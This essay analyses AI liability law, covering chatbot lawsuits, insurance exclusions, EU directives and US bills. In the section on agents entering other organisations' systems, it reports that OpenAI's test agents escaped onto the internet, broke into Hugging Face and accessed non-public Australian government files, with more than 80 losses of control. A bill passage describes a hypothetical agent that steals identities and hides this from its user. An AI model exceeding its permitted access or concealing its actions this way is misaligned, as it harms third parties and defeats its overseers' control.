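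British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, accusing it of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (2026), a report from the Lithuanian news outlet tv3.lt. If the claim succeeds, developers will have more reason to report threats they notice. But a developer that never looked at its users' conversations might face less liability than one that did, unless the court also asks what the company should have noticed.

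The closest thing to a verdict on AI comes from a social media case, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the trial judge upheld the verdict, distinguishing harm caused by Instagram's design from harm caused by its content. The distinction matters because Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer has a weaker claim to that protection. Meta expects to win on appeal, and the verdict is an uncertain guide until the appeals end.

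### What developers changed

Developers have changed their products since the first suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in the Raine and Wan cases, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026.

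The timing fits the idea that liability makes developers more careful, but the same deaths brought bad publicity and attention from regulators. Developers often replace their models anyway, and OpenAI hasn't attributed the withdrawal of GPT-4o to the lawsuits. All of these changes came after people had died, whereas the economic models are mainly about precautions taken before the first accident. Outsiders can't see how many of those precautions a company took because it feared a lawsuit.

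At least the law doesn't discourage repairs much. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, developers' agents got into the systems of several organisations that were not involved in the developers' tests. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's own report, which Metz and Stone summarise in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had reached the open internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed. OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

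This incident bears on the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over behaviour that nobody can predict or prevent. OpenAI knew six weeks before the attack that its agents were getting out. A plaintiff could argue that the harm was foreseeable and name a precaution, either closing the gap or stopping the tests. Ramakrishnan seems to be right that ordinary negligence would have been enough for this incident.

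By contrast, the law professor Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the break-in a perfect example of why courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI. But he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which weakens the example, because strict liability matters most when the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. He is more convincing when he argues that strict liability would spare juries from deciphering cutting-edge research. He accepts that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, so a claim over stolen data would extend it.

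Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the AI hack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. In August, Delangue told CNN that the talks were going well and that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). None of the organisations whose systems agents entered in 2026 is known to have sued or received money.

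That is discouraging for anyone who relies on private lawsuits. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, and the attacker had published much of the evidence. If a victim in that position doesn't sue, other victims are probably much less likely to be compensated. Hugging Face may have had other reasons not to sue, though. The agents used credentials that it had left exposed, so OpenAI could have argued that it was careless too. Delangue may also have valued the records he asked for more than damages, and a court would have had no obvious reason to make OpenAI share them with everyone.

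California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The attorney general wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

One of California's two claims is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state asks the court to weigh the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value. If the judge agrees, the claim could cover decisions about activity levels that an ordinary negligence suit would miss.

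The civil penalties are small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions. If the court counted each occasion as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total about $400,000. OpenAI earns that in roughly five minutes at the revenue reported in August. A court could count violations differently, and the claim on profits could be worth far more.

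The 80 incidents also illustrate Ramakrishnan's warning about test records, since a developer that had counted fewer incidents and published less would have given the attorney general less to use. OpenAI reported the incidents itself, and he then made them central to his public case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His complaint also cites the company's published research on how hard capable models are to supervise.

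In a similar incident in June, an OpenAI agent collecting health statistics accessed non-public files on Australian government websites. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the company didn't detect this until August, told the government in September, and had broken no current law. The government now plans to create a regulator, require companies to report breaches, and perhaps make failing to prevent them a criminal offence. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, much like the protected disclosure that would make testing less risky for a developer.

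### Insurers and surveyed firms

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that uses one doesn't pay when a client's chatbot injures somebody. If the client is a small deployer, its victims can then collect no more than the value of its assets.

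Other insurers sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay if a chatbot performs much worse than it did when it was assessed. Such cover suits errors that an insurer can measure, such as a fall in accuracy, but is less useful for a rare dangerous ability that the assessment missed.

Frontier developers have little insurance compared with the harm they might do. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.15 percent of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

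If insurers can tell how careful a developer is, they should charge less to one that tests for longer. Premiums would therefore be the best evidence of whether they can, but insurers negotiate most AI liability cover in private, so outsiders can't check. Trout argues that insurance controls risk best when the law makes a single party liable without proof of fault. That seems plausible, because the insurer then has to estimate only the harm, not whether a jury would find its client negligent.

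Abraham and Sharkey expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable. If courts take this view, insurance exclusions could become an argument for lighter liability. That would be unfortunate in the case of catastrophes, because some of the reasons they are hard to insure are also reasons to deter them.

We learn even less from surveys of firms. When the European Commission proposed new liability rules in 2022, it relied on a 2020 survey of European enterprises. Liability was among the top three barriers to using AI, and 43 percent of the firms that planned to use AI but hadn't yet named it as one. These firms were mostly potential deployers, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. Their answers also don't distinguish a fear of paying too much from uncertainty about who would pay. Shifting liability to developers would relieve both worries for deployers,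 so the survey isn't evidence that less liability overall would help.

### Liability laws and bills

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for victims who could show carelessness to prove that it had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

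The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anybody was careless. If the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. This presumption resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction inference.

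Courts will also presume a defect when a manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. That penalizes a developer for withholding test records but not for failing to create them. The directive compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it. It also probably wouldn't cover a model still in testing.

The most original proposal in the United States is Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities through fake e-mails and hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the same conduct by a person would be a wrong, and that neither the user nor any firm that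 modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

The bill is the closest any legislature has come to manufacturer residual liability, the rule under which the manufacturer pays if nobody else was at fault. It also deals with the problem in the California suicide cases by having courts presume that an AI system had whatever state of mind they would infer from the same behaviour in a person. Like manufacturer residual liability, it does little about deliberate misuse.

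Congress has considered both tightening and loosening the rules for AI developers. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same year, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would shield developers from suits over tools that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The shield addresses the risk that liability will drive suppliers out of useful markets, as happened with medical implants. It would also weaken developers' incentive to make their tools more accurate, unless professionals use the published information to choose among tools.

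The Future of Life Institute's model bill is aimed at catastrophes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a harm qualifies if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Its main provisions are these:

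- Every frontier developer in the chain is liable for the whole loss and can recover shares from the others.
- A developer that publishes weights is liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives for five years.
- Contracts that make deployers reimburse the developer are void.
- Developers can't force victims into arbitration, and victims can bring class actions.

Most of these address weaknesses of liability described earlier, such as the low chance of payment and contracts that push losses onto firms that can't test the model. But the thresholds create a new weakness. Victims of a $1.1 billion accident would not need to prove fault, while victims of a $900 million accident would have to rely on existing law and usually would. This gives developers a useful incentive to keep any single failure small, but also a reason to dispute whether an accident reached the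 threshold.

The count can cover a single event or any 12-month period, so a chatbot that caused 100 suicides in a year could qualify, although the bill is meant for disasters. The break-ins of 2026 would not have come near the thresholds. The institute's summary doesn't include compulsory insurance either, so the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example would still choose the basic safety regime.

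| Measure | Status | Incentive problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Victims can't prove that carelessness caused the harm | Careful developers ignore residual harm |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Victims can't prove what the developer did wrong | Harm to companies and harm from unreleased models |
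| Rhode Island SB 358 | Proposed | Nobody is liable for an agent's wrongful acts | Deliberate misuse by users |
| RISE Act | Proposed | Developers withdraw from useful professional markets | Weaker reason to improve accuracy |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Draft | Developers ignore residual catastrophic harm | Developers that can't pay |
| Australian reporting rules | Planned for 2027 | Developers keep incidents to themselves | Compensation for victims |

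### Injuries and settlements that stay private

The suits and incidents above are not a fair sample of the harm AI does. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two months to notice the Australian breach. Developers also decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to the Czech article *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (Computertrends). A developer with poor monitoring may therefore have the fewest known incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Such a rule is in their interest because it would end the disadvantage of disclosing more than their rivals.

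Lawyers choose which injuries to sue over, and they have mostly chosen deaths. Courts may dismiss claims over less severe harm early. According to Mondaq's guide to product liability claims, a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against a gambling company in December 2025 because New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. Chatbot users in that state who suffered only distress could face the same obstacle.

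Nearly all the suits described here are against OpenAI, and none concerns an open-weight model. OpenAI has many users, plenty of money and logs of what its chatbot wrote, so it would attract lawsuits even if it were more careful than its rivals. The lack of open-weight cases fits the prediction that victims will struggle to trace harm to published weights, but it could also be because fewer people use such models as companions.

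Settlements distort the picture further. Suppose 100 families have claims against a developer, 60 of them strong and 40 weak, and the developer quietly settles 50 of the strong ones. If the rest go to trial and juries decide correctly, the families win 10 of 50 cases. Judging by the public record, the developer would seem to have been careless in a fifth of the cases, when the true share was three-fifths. Even correct verdicts could therefore mislead other developers about what courts expect and researchers about how careful the industry is.

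Private settlements also hide the amount paid, so nobody outside the *Garcia* case can tell whether the payment was large enough to change how a company tests its next model. Settlements with attorneys general are usually public, so the public is more likely to learn what a developer had to pay and what it promised to change from the states' suits against OpenAI than from the families' suits.
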